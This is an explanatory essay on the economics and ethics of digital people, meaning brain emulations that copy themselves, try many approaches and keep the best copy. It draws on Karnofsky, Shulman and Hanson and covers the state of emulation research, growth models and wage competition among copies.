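# Digital people who copy themselves, try many approaches and keep the best copy: the economics and the risks

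## What digital people are and how they could select among their own copies

A digital person is a mind with human-like abilities that runs as software, and none exists today. Most writers on the subject picture a detailed computer simulation of a particular human, which lives in a virtual environment and reacts to events there as the biological original would. The idea interests philosophers and economists because a user could copy such a mind exactly, store it, restart it later and run it faster on better hardware, as users can with other software but not with a body. A digital person could put a hundred copies of herself to work on one problem, each with a different approach, and then make more copies of the one that did best.

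Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, mentioned this possibility in one sentence of his 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. Digital people could copy themselves hundreds of times to attack a problem or gain a skill, he wrote, "then keep only the most successful version and make many copies of that version." He presented this as one use of temporary copies and did not estimate the productivity gain. Carl Shulman had already worked through more elaborate forms of the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a short paper on how groups of related copies might evolve.

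### From a brain to a program

Both men mainly have in mind digital people created by brain emulation, which means writing software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. (The economist Robin Hanson calls such minds "ems".) Karnofsky breaks the work into four steps in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, the companion piece to his essay. Neuroscientists learn to observe and characterize the key details of what a brain does, programmers write software that simulates those details, a computer runs the software, and somebody supplies a virtual body and surroundings, which could be plain as long as the person can talk, read and type. He guesses that the neuroscience is the hard part.

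A convincing imitation of a person would not necessarily count as a digital person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that matches them by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could reproduce the diarist's style very well, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters when people are copied to work on hard problems, because the original has usually never met such problems, and a model that only imitates past output is likely to fail on them.

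Karnofsky believes that a sufficiently detailed emulation would be conscious. He imagines having his neurons replaced one at a time with devices that send exactly the same signals. His behaviour would never change, and he would never notice anything fading. He adds that the effects on productivity would be much the same even if he were wrong. Copying and selecting could work on unconscious minds too, although the ethics would look very different.

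The procedure requires three abilities. The first is exact copying, so that every copy starts with all of the original's memories, skills and motives and diverges only afterwards. The second is adjustable speed. More hardware could fit months of thought into days, and a slower setting would save money. The third is the saved state, a record of a mind at one moment from which any number of copies can start. Saved states make the comparison fair, because the hundredth copy begins exactly where the first did. They also limit the damage from failure, because a bad attempt uses computing time but leaves the stored original untouched.

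### The procedure, step by step

For example, a digital engineer might have to design a cooling system that weighs half as much as the existing one, without knowing which of many approaches will work.

1. She saves her state, rested and with the whole brief in her head.
2. She starts 100 copies from that saved state. Each knows everything she knows and remembers having agreed to the plan.
3. She gives each copy a different approach. One tries a new alloy, another questions the airflow figures in the specification.
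4. The copies run. If each gets 30 days of its own time and the hardware runs them at ten times human speed, the work takes three days on the calendar and 3,000 engineer-days of computing.
5. Her employer tests the 100 designs for weight, cooling and cost. This is the selection test, the measure that decides which copy stays.
6. The employer keeps the copy with the best result and saves its state.
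7. That copy multiplies. If 40 similar jobs are waiting, 40 copies of the winner take them on.
8. The other 99 copies face deletion, storage or retirement, which means living on at a much slower and cheaper speed.

The employer can decide separately whether to keep the winning design and whether to keep the copy that produced it. If the employer needs only one cooling system, the drawings may be enough, and there is no special reason to make more copies of the mind that drew them. That mind is worth keeping when it has learned something the drawings do not contain, such as a feel for which shortcuts are safe. The 99 unsuccessful copies will also have learned things, mostly about what does not work, but only their written notes will survive unless someone finds a way to merge minds that have diverged.

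### Four variants

In the cooling system example, the copies work independently on one problem, and the employer needs only one good answer. Karnofsky's sentence also covers learning a skill in many ways. Suppose the engineer needs to master fluid dynamics. Her copies study with different teachers, books and exercises, and the employer examines them all and keeps the best. The employer has to keep the whole copy because nobody can separate the skill from the mind that learned it. Testing is also harder, because a tester can weigh a cooling system, but an exam can only be used to predict how well a copy will do on new work.

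Shulman describes a method that selects among moments in one mind's life. People's output varies widely with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and they can't work while asleep. An employer could save the engineer's state at regular intervals and find the moment when she worked best. Each short task would go to a fresh copy, which would start from that moment, do the task and disappear. For a longer job, she would first absorb the necessary material, and the employer would then save her again and start copies from the new state to do the job in pieces. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. He also notes that it works like a one-time multiplier, since it is limited by how well a given mind works in its best hour.

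Shulman expects more from training over generations. Experimenters would train thousands or even millions of copies with different educational techniques, test them, and base the next generation on the best performers. They could also alter the emulation software itself to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects most such alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, with an occasional success that makes up for the rest. In the engineer's case, 100 copies might each train for a year, and the best would supply the next 100. After five rounds, the surviving mind would have five years of training, selected from 500 copy-years of trials. Each generation would start with everything its parent had learned, which animal offspring do not inherit.

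Some of the methods the experimenters found would work only on that one engineer, while others would also help unrelated minds. Shulman points out that the more specific the methods are to one mind, the larger the cumulative advantage for a group of related copies that experiments on itself in this way.

### Searching and dividing work

All four variants use copies to search for something better, but copies can also divide a job. If the engineer's firm wants a whole aircraft, 100 copies can design 100 parts, all of which go into the finished machine. The gains are limited by how well the job splits and how much time the copies spend coordinating. When 100 copies search for one cooling system, the firm uses one result and discards most of the other 99, so the return depends on how much the attempts differ and whether the test can identify the best one. If the engineers and their instructions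 were identical, the extra copies would add to the cost but produce roughly the same answer.

The two uses overlap in practice. Shulman's peak-state copies would often each do part of a larger job, so the labour would be divided among workers picked by an earlier search. But an argument for one use does not necessarily support the other, and the most dramatic forecasts of growth from copying rest largely on the number of extra workers.

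### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*.

Wiring maps are further along. Researchers make them from dead tissue, which they fix chemically, slice, photograph and trace, so present methods destroy the brain. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. For humans, the largest volume mapped at comparable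 resolution is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, in which proofreaders have finished checking 104 of roughly 16,000 cells.

A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but it lacks their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). One research group filled these gaps with a crude guess, giving every neuron in an earlier fly map the same settings, and found that the resulting model still reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems joined that model to a simulated fly body, and its chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, an organization concerned with brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests.

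Eon Systems claims much less in its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team explains that it chose by hand how a few neurons steer the body, that separately trained controllers do the walking, and that learning is largely missing. Mineault's verdict on the wider run of fly demonstrations that year was that "we have not uploaded flies".

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a whole human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time, but the team had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a newer project that plans to train an AI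 model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people. Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, that model would be a simulation however accurate its predictions, because such imaging cannot resolve individual neurons.

Schons, who led the 2025 report, thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a fish larva could arrive in three to eight years, and a convincing mouse emulation, costing about a billion dollars, in the 2030s. He expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also describes it as "likely a few decades away".

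He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from data pooled from many brains. This would matter little for copying and selecting, which requires a capable mind but not a particular person's. It would matter much more if the emulations could not learn. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, most existing models keep the strengths of the connections between neurons fixed, and a human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but form no new memories. An engineer emulated like this could not spend a month on a design, let alone study fluid dynamics a hundred different ways.

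Cost is the other open question, and estimates vary widely. Karnofsky guessed in 2021 that existing hardware might already be enough to run a digital person. He relied on a best guess that matching a brain's inputs and outputs takes 10^15 operations per second, which then required about $100,000 worth of computers, or $10 million for the engineer's 100 copies. The memo assumes a detailed biological model and estimates 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. It finds that memory is the tighter limit, because one emulation at natural speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. At the central figure of 20,000, the engineer's copies would need two million processors, or 5 percent of all the AI computing power that the memo projects for the end of 2026. Which estimate is closer depends on how much biological detail a working mind needs, and neuroscientists do not know.

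### If AI comes first

The memo mainly argues that human emulations will come too late to matter. Its author expects AI systems with general human-level ability within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even if those systems then took over the research, emulation would need another six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more likely over a year, because preparing tissue, scanning it and validating the method on mice all take time. Only a few emulations could run at first, since 1 percent of the computing power projected for 2026 would support about 20. By the time the engineer could make her hundred copies, an employer would have AI systems that could do the design work more cheaply. The calculations are rough, were made with help from an AI model, and cover only the period around the arrival of advanced AI. Still, on present evidence it is hard to dispute that such AI systems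 will arrive before emulations.

Karnofsky accepts that order but thinks digital people could come within decades, because advanced AI would speed up all of science. He sees no sign that neuroscience alone will produce them soon. Schons is more sceptical about the speed-up, since so much of the work is handling tissue. Karnofsky also says his argument has always covered any digital entity with moral value and at least the skill and ingenuity of people today, whether or not it is a copy of a human brain.

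The selection procedure requires even less than that: a mind whose state can be stored and duplicated, attempts that turn out differently, a test that can rank them, and enough computing power to run them all. None of these conditions requires neurons. A trained AI model is already a file from which its developer can start as many copies as the hardware allows, whether or not any such system is a person. So the objection that AI comes first affects who is likely to do the copying, but not how the procedure works. Some variants would carry over to AI less well than others. Shulman's variant, which reuses a mind at its best moment, helps because humans get tired and bored, so a mind that never tired would gain less from it.

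## The view that copying and selecting would make progress much faster

Karnofsky's sentence about keeping the best copy is a small part of a larger argument about growth. He starts that argument in *The Duplicator* (2021) with a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that makes an identical copy of anyone who walks in. Anyone can use it as often as they like, though each copy costs something to make. He then asks what would happen to the economy.

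On this view, progress would speed up partly because people whom nobody can replace would stop being scarce. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, could follow up the ideas she has no time for, and other copies could go into physics or computer science. Some of the demand for such people surely depends on their being unique. If a thousand copies of the president each met a voter, the meetings would mean less. But Karnofsky expects copying to do much more than relieve busy people, because the copies would have ideas of their own.

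### The growth loop

In his illustration, two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so there is food for eight. The population grows to eight, and each person has a weaker idea that raises the harvest by only half. Because there are eight of these ideas, food reaches 205 units. More ideas lead to more output, which supports more people, who have more ideas.

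In a second example, each copy costs 10 units of output. A hundred people produce 100 units a year, and new ideas raise productivity by 5 percent a year. A year later, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in all. Growth speeds up even if ideas never add more than 5 percent a year, because a more productive worker can pay for more copies. One worker's yearly output buys a tenth of a copy in the first year and a quarter of one in the twentieth, when total output is growing by about 32 percent a year. If the population stayed at 100, output would grow by a steady 5 percent a year. Karnofsky ran the copying economy in a spreadsheet until the numbers were too large for the software to display. A version in which the population grew at a steady rate ran for about 1,000 years without this problem.

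*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a general condition for this kind of acceleration. It models output as Y = A × K^β, where A is productivity, K is the stock of everything that output can buy more of, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1 percent. Research makes A grow at a rate proportional to I^λ / A^φ, where I is investment in research. A higher φ means that the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, and a lower λ means that extra investment yields less extra progress.

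If all inputs grow by 1 percent, output rises by β percent directly and, in the long run, by another λ/φ percent through better technology. If β + λ/φ is greater than 1, output grows faster than the inputs, so the economy can expand the inputs even faster.

Copying matters because it would let output buy workers as well as machines, so K would include both. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from US data. In another of their models they give labour an exponent of 0.7, which leaves a β of 0.3 for machines. Without copying, λ/φ + β is therefore 0.62, and growth does not accelerate. With copying, β rises to about 1, because a second set of factories and workers doubles output, and the second factory can use the same cooling system without anyone having to invent it again. The sum is then about 1.32, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

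*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report Karnofsky relies on, uses the same mechanism to explain past growth. The growth rate of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3 percent. For most of that time, more output meant more food and so more people. Around 1880 this link between output and population broke in the richer countries, where people began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Income per head in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year since 1900. A Duplicator would restore the link, because nobody would have to spend twenty years raising a copy before it could work.

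Researchers disagree about how well history fits this story. Davidson cites a study of five regions that were isolated from one another, whose ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. However, a model built on the loop fails to predict how fast growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, and most papers on very long-run growth instead propose a single structural change at that point. The ancient figures are too uncertain to settle the question. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky accepts that history may have been a series of separate growth modes, one for farming and another for industry. He thinks his conclusions would survive, but with weaker support. That seems fair, because the equations do not depend on the ancient data, although the case that they describe real economies partly does.

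### How fast, and at what price

The world economy has doubled every few decades over the last century. With a Duplicator, Karnofsky writes, it could double "every year or month" until it approached physical limits such as the available energy. Doubling every month would multiply the economy by about 4,000 in a year. Karnofsky's claim goes far beyond what the growth models establish. Davidson asks only whether growth could exceed 30 percent a year, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. At that rate, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years.

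Even on the lower bar, Davidson concludes that such growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation and explosive growth by then are about as likely as not. The experts in a survey that Davidson reviews were much more conservative. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that income per head would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100, though the survey didn't prompt them to think about AI. The closest thing to support for a monthly doubling is a 2000 paper in which Hanson extrapolated from past growth modes to a doubling time of two weeks or less. Cold Takes treats that as a best guess if the modes follow a regular pattern, but nobody has strong reasons to believe they do.

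Growth depends heavily on the price of a copy. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu assume no technological progress and let the economy spend its output on digital workers. Growth still exceeds 30 percent a year if a worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output invested. They estimate that a worker would cost $15,000, so investing 20 percent of output would be enough. That estimate assumes that a mind needs 10^15 operations per second, the same figure Karnofsky used. If a mind needs ten times as many, they consider explosive growth unlikely at current prices.

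Detailed brain emulations might cost far more than Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate. The 2026 memo on emulation estimated that running one human mind would take about 20,000 H100 processors. At Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $30,000 each, the hardware for one worker would cost $600 million, or 40,000 times their estimate. Computing prices halve about every two and a half years on the trend they cite, so the gap would take nearly 40 years to close. Even if Karnofsky's loop is sound, it might therefore not start when the first emulation runs, unless a working mind needs much less biological detail or somebody finds far more efficient software.

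Other kinds of work, which the growth economist Charles Jones calls weak links, could also hold growth back. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but humans still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a similar case from the history of automation in the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft whose numbers they describe as preliminary. The objection is weaker against digital people than against AI systems with uneven abilities, since a copy of a human researcher can both choose the matrix and invert it, though it is stronger where the remaining work is physical.

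### The missing bodies

Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, considers whether digital people would add less to growth than duplicated humans because they have no bodies. He thinks this is a minor problem, because a digital person could do any job that a person can do remotely and could probably learn to pilot a robot. More importantly, digital people would only have to be able to make more computers to keep the growth loop going.

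That requires raw materials, research, manufacturing and energy. Digital people could do the research entirely in software. Robots could in principle do the mining and run the factories, and better design and automated production would make solar panels cheaper. If the Earth ran short of any resource, digital people could design spacecraft to bring more from elsewhere.

Karnofsky's account of what is possible is persuasive, but he gives no costs or timetable. Erdil and Besiroglu note that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000, and that their $15,000 figure excludes robots. If every digital worker needed a robot at that price, the economy would have to invest more than 80 percent of its output to reach 30 percent growth. Most workers would not need one, and mass production should lower the price. Still, the loop could go no faster than robots could build factories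 and power plants, however quickly the designers thought.

### What digital people add

Digital people would have several advantages over the people who walk out of a Duplicator. Karnofsky suggests that they might run thousands or millions of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a year of thought would take less than nine hours. Managers could also speed up or slow down whole teams so that each finished its part of a project just when the next team needed it. They could then carry out plans that one late delivery would ruin today. People might also be more willing to make copies for short jobs if those copies could retire afterwards.

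Copying also makes it possible to select the best performer and make more of them. In *The Duplicator*, copies of the singer Beyoncé specialize in different genres and try out different lives, and Karnofsky expects that people would prefer at least one copy's music to the original's. That copy could then make more copies of herself. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point about AI workers: an employer can copy the best-performing system, but must hire humans from a pool that varies widely in intelligence, conscientiousness and other traits.

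Suppose that in Karnofsky's hundred-person economy, selection finds a copy who produces 20 percent more than the rest and costs the same to duplicate. A population of such workers can pay for enough new copies to grow 12 percent a year instead of 10, just as it could if copies were cheaper. After 20 years it is 43 percent larger than it would have been and produces 72 percent more, even with no other rise in productivity.

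The trials also use labor. If 100 copies spend a year on attempts and produce nothing else of use, the 20 percent gain makes up for that labor only after copies of the winner have worked 500 worker-years. Fifty such copies would need ten years, and 5,000 would need about five weeks. Selection is therefore most worthwhile when the winner can be copied many times, and the large populations that Karnofsky predicts would help make it worthwhile.

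His own proposals for protecting copies would make copying more expensive. In the optimistic scenario in the Cold Takes FAQ, each new digital person must start with a prepaid contract for running time that lasts until at least 100 years after the biological original's birth. A copy of a 40-year-old engineer would therefore need at least 60 years. Even at a thousandth of normal speed, running her for 60 years would take as much computing as running her at normal speed for about 22 days, which is not much less than the 30 days she spent on the cooling system.

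Most growth models ignore the difference between having more researchers and having better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI systems do with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks that they can do at all. Greater efficiency has the same effect as adding automated researchers. If only efficiency improves, progress eventually stalls on the tasks that no AI can do, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

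Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which must exceed 1 for AI progress to keep accelerating with no extra hardware or human researchers. From recent data he estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error, and progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations. These estimates cover AI research alone and leave out the computing power that experiments need. Selection could raise efficiency by finding a copy who does the same work in half the time. It could also raise capability by finding a copy who masters something all the others failed at, which adding more identical copies could not do. None of this shows how much a hundred attempts at the same problem would gain over one, since parallel researchers often repeat each other's work.

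### Experiments with copies

Karnofsky sees a second route to progress through better knowledge of people. He thinks the social sciences lag behind physics and biology largely because it is hard to make clean comparisons between people. For example, comparing people who meditate with people who don't doesn't reliably show whether meditation helps, because the two groups differ in many other ways. A randomized trial recruits enough people for those differences to average out, but this is expensive and the result is often still ambiguous.

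A digital person could make a copy who meditates for several years, possibly running at high speed, and see how the copy turns out. If she likes the result, she can take up meditation herself and make all her future copies from the version of her that benefited.

The statistical gain could be large. Suppose nine-tenths of the variation in people's contentment at the end of a trial comes from differences between them at the start. Copies of one person start out identical, so a trial that compares them needs only a tenth as many participants to give equally precise results. But the result would apply only to the person who was copied, so researchers would need to copy many different people to learn what meditation does for people in general. A copy who meditates also knows that she is meditating, so her expectations could still affect the outcome.

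Karnofsky also describes more ambitious experiments. Researchers could pay New Yorkers to make copies who move to Chicago, and any copy who regretted the move could choose to be replaced by a copy of the New York version. He admits this raises questions about personal identity. To test for prejudice, someone could have her copies hear the same argument from speakers who appear to differ in race or gender and see whether the copies reach different conclusions. Other copies could spend years on a question such as what she wants from life and report back to her.

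He expects copies to cooperate because they share the original's aims, receive a comfortable retirement in return, or regard the original as the same person or at least care about her. Before making a copy, a person can also consider whether she would cooperate in the copy's place, since the copy will begin in the same state of mind.

All of this depends on informed consent. Karnofsky warns that without enough protection for it, digital people could suffer "an enormous amount of abuse". He imagines a rule that lets server owners run anything on their servers, including copies of anyone. People could then experiment on copies, force them to work, or publish them so that other server owners could do the same. In his own scenario, though, copies have full rights and owe their creators nothing, so a copy could presumably leave an experiment that the original had agreed to. Consent could also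 weaken without coercion. Karnofsky expects that people might have to take the test for prejudice whether they liked it or not, because others would come to expect the results.

### Very good or very bad

Karnofsky concludes that a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that how it begins could permanently determine which. A good outcome needs at least basic rights for digital people from the start, then a long period in which they become wiser than people are today, perhaps with the help of better social science. They could then end disease, poverty and violence. In a bad outcome, digital people spread through the galaxy too quickly, or somebody fixes a society's rules in its software too early, and an enormous population has to live with the result. *The Duplicator* adds the risk that people race to make as many copies of themselves as possible to take over the population.

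The growth he predicts would make the good version harder to reach, because it leaves so little time for patient decisions. If the economy doubled every month and a parliament took a year to agree on the rights of copies, the economy would be about 4,000 times larger by the time the law passed.

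## The view that markets and contracts would govern the copying

Robin Hanson thinks prices would settle most of these questions before any parliament could. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he argued that the main limits on copying would be economic and political, meaning who wants to pay for copies and who tries to stop them. He developed the idea in his book *The Age of Em* (2016) and discussed it again in a 2026 Foresight Institute talk, *The Age of EM*.

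Both the paper and the book assume that brain emulation arrives while other AI is still far behind people. The book puts such AI at less than halfway to human ability. That order now looks unlikely. Hanson's reasoning about wages would still apply to any worker whom employers can copy cheaply, but only while nothing cheaper can do the same work.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who already runs as software. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her, and under the terms she keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy starts from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy's life to be worth living. For that, the copy's wages, plus the interest on any money it starts with, must cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, nobody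 needs to give the copy its hardware and body. It can borrow the money to buy them and still find life worth living while it pays off the debt.

The lawyer may also enjoy the company of copies or dislike the competition, which would lower or raise the income she requires. But there is some expected income at which she will agree to be copied, and she can keep agreeing until wages fall to that level.

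Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and three of them run as software. The first would not want a copy to live on less than $80,000 a year, the second on less than $50,000 and the third on less than $20,000. Each copy also needs $5,000 a year to repay the loan for its hardware. As pay falls, the first lawyer stops making copies at $85,000, the second at $55,000 and the third at $25,000. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, nearly all of them copies of the third, and the other two cannot find work on terms they would accept. Hanson's argument requires only a few people like the third lawyer, just enough that they cannot conspire to keep pay up.

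He measures wages by the piece of work, not by the hour. A lawyer who drafts twice as fast can charge half as much per contract and live equally well, so competition rewards ability as well as willingness to live on little.

Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early digital people would lack ordinary bodies. A large family of copies would also think too much alike to do well in trades where creativity is valued. In contract law the sameness might help, because a client who has used one copy knows what to expect from the next. Where no digital person has the right training, one could borrow money and make a copy to learn the trade.

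*The Age of Em* estimates that once developers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. Hanson calls such wages Malthusian and notes that most humans lived on them before the industrial era. Digital people might work 12 hours of each subjective day, but they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and they could spend their free time in very comfortable virtual surroundings. Wages would make up a larger share of world income, even though each worker would earn less.

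These results depend partly on Hanson's assumptions. In the book, he generally assumes competitive markets with little government regulation.

### Why wages could fall to subsistence

The copying could stop at either of two points. Hanson calls the first a values limit, where almost no capable person still thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. He calls the second a subsistence limit, where digital people could not support themselves on a lower wage. For example, a lawyer who rents less computing time to save money eventually drafts too few contracts to pay for the time she still rents.

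Hanson thinks that if people's values stayed as they are, the copying would stop while wages were still well above subsistence, because few people who would make productive digital workers would accept so little. But he expects values to change, which can happen through copying even if no individual changes her mind. In the example, the third lawyer was content with $20,000 from the start, and copying increased lawyers like her from one in three of the digital lawyers to nearly all of them.

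Something similar could happen among ordinary humans, if people who want very large families pass that wish on. But that would take many generations, and the economy changes much faster. Digital people could multiply as fast as factories built the hardware. A copy also has all of her original's values, whereas children pick up many of theirs from sources other than their parents. Hanson therefore expects the values of a few unusual early volunteers to dominate soon. Further change would then depend on how far people's values drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances.

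Lenders would speed up the process. Hanson expects investors who finance copies to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because these people have the best chance of repaying. In ordinary evolution, unsuitable lineages disappear only after they fail, but a lender can turn them down in advance. Lenders or others might also try to alter people's values with the equivalent of drugs, or even with torture, and rerun each experiment from the same saved state until something worked. Hanson doesn't advocate this, though he thinks someone would do it if it were effective. He suspects that human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

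Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a lineage the highest long-run return on its wealth, including the wealth it invests in copies, skills and leisure. People who are reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a smaller share of total wealth and population. Those who copy themselves because they love the idea of having many copies would be numerous for a while but would eventually lose out too.

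An invented example shows why. Suppose a lineage gets back three times what it spends on new copies in a good year and loses all of it in a bad year, and that good and bad years are equally common. After ten good years and ten bad ones, a lineage that risks 5 percent of its wealth each year is about 55 percent richer, and one that risks 25 percent has more than tripled its wealth. A lineage that risks 60 percent starts out with far more copies than the others, but after the same twenty years it has lost 72 percent of its wealth. Hanson suggests in a footnote that evolution would favour people who value the results of short, independent gambles roughly by their logarithm. In this example, people who followed that rule would risk exactly 25 percent each year.

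He expects digital people to give up comforts that add nothing to long-run productivity but keep the ones that do, so they would not become as poor as possible. He also expects them to care less about the death of a copy. Some ventures pay well on average even though most copies who try them will fail, run out of money and lose their hardware. A lineage that accepts such losses can take opportunities that others refuse.

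### Who pays for the training

The lawyer in Hanson's example already knew contract law, but most work takes training first. For training, *The Age of Em* describes something close to the procedure in Karnofsky's sentence. A lineage trains one copy and then makes many, which spreads the cost of training across them. Employers want workers whose productivity varies little but trainees who vary a lot, presumably because a lineage can drop the poor trainees and copy the best one.

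Somebody has to pay for all the trainees, including those who fail. In 1994 Hanson compared the problem to software, which costs a lot to write and almost nothing to duplicate, so the seller has to charge well above the cost of one more copy. If training a patent specialist costs $1 million and her lineage fills 1,000 jobs for ten years, each copy has to bring in $100 a year more than she costs to run, ignoring interest. If there are only ten such jobs, each copy has to bring in an extra $10,000 a year. Either way, the lineage has to limit its own numbers, because any member could make extra copies and undercut the others. Hanson thought some lineages would decide centrally about copying, while others might manage with informal understandings.

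Robin Hanson described a contract to govern copying in replies to readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, under the post *Boost For Being Best*. The lineage pays for a member's training and marketing, and she owes it a fraction of her wages. When a new job comes up, she can start a copy to take it if the copy will also pay the fraction. Because she owes this fraction, she cannot agree to work for bare subsistence.

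One reader thought that a single defector could end the arrangement. A copy facing deletion will accept a wage lower than her lineage allows if that lets her survive. Her own copies then undercut everyone else, and pay falls until it equals the cost of computing. The reader could not see how to deter her, since she already faces death and it would be odd for the lineage to buy computing time to punish her. If the lineage owned its members outright, one copy would have to be the slavemaster of the rest and guard data that is also a clever mind trying to escape. The reader did not think loyalty would hold the group together either, since people do not routinely sacrifice their lives for relatives. Shulman disagrees about loyalty among copies.

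Hanson answered that lineages need such contracts to cover their fixed costs, and that those without them go bankrupt. This explains why a surviving lineage would want binding contracts, but not how they would be enforced. If nobody could enforce them, perhaps nobody would pay for training.

Hanson's 1994 paper suggests that lenders could refuse anyone whose lineage includes a deliberate defaulter, or lend only to a lineage as a whole, which would give its members a reason to watch one another. A defector also needs hardware and clients, and a court could fine the hardware owner or the client much more easily than it could punish her. Her skills will also go out of date, and nobody who knows her history will pay to retrain her. None of this does much to deter defection in jobs that need little training, where pay would probably fall to about the cost of computing.

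Hanson also called lineages a best case for an organization that its members control, because the members are so alike. A reader replied with a case that looks much like copying and selecting. When an important new technology arrives, the cheapest plan is for one member to learn it, after which the lineage switches off all the others and makes new copies of that one. Members with a normal fear of death would vote against the plan, so the most efficient lineages might be those that give their members no vote. This seems a serious difficulty, because each copy would want to be the one who stays, even if they agree about nearly everything else.

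### Would employers copy the most docile?

Much of *The Age of Em* predicts how copies of people would behave from how people usually behave in similar situations. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, objected that Hanson also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. In his June 2016 review, Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Facts about ordinary humans would then be a poor guide. Caplan (2016) added later that month that the analysis "hinges on which people get emulated", and that if employers copied such people and enslaved them, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong.

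Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*. Caplan did so and judged the book 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside a few of the quotations Caplan had picked and counted 12 disagreements in the remaining 19, or 63 percent. Half of the 12 came from the assumption that digital people would be like robots, and without those the figure would have been 31 percent.

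Hanson and Caplan agree that competition would find the most productive combination of people, training and mental adjustments. But Hanson thinks the best evidence about that combination comes from the most productive people alive today, and the ones he knows are not robot-like. He used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none claimed that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. Caplan cited no research on the point. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson adds that personality researchers class docility as part of passivity, which goes with agreeableness, neuroticism and less openness to experience. Of these, he thinks only agreeableness would make people more productive in most jobs.

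Robin Hanson concedes in *Caplan on Age of Em* that digital people might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than today's workers, but he doesn't think this would ruin the analogy between the two. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and people today still understand those men by comparison with themselves.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander had predicted that employers would go further and drug their workers until they could think about nothing but the task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks make people more productive and that people whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities they would miss if they stayed focused. He limits this claim to the early period and gives no assurances about the long run.

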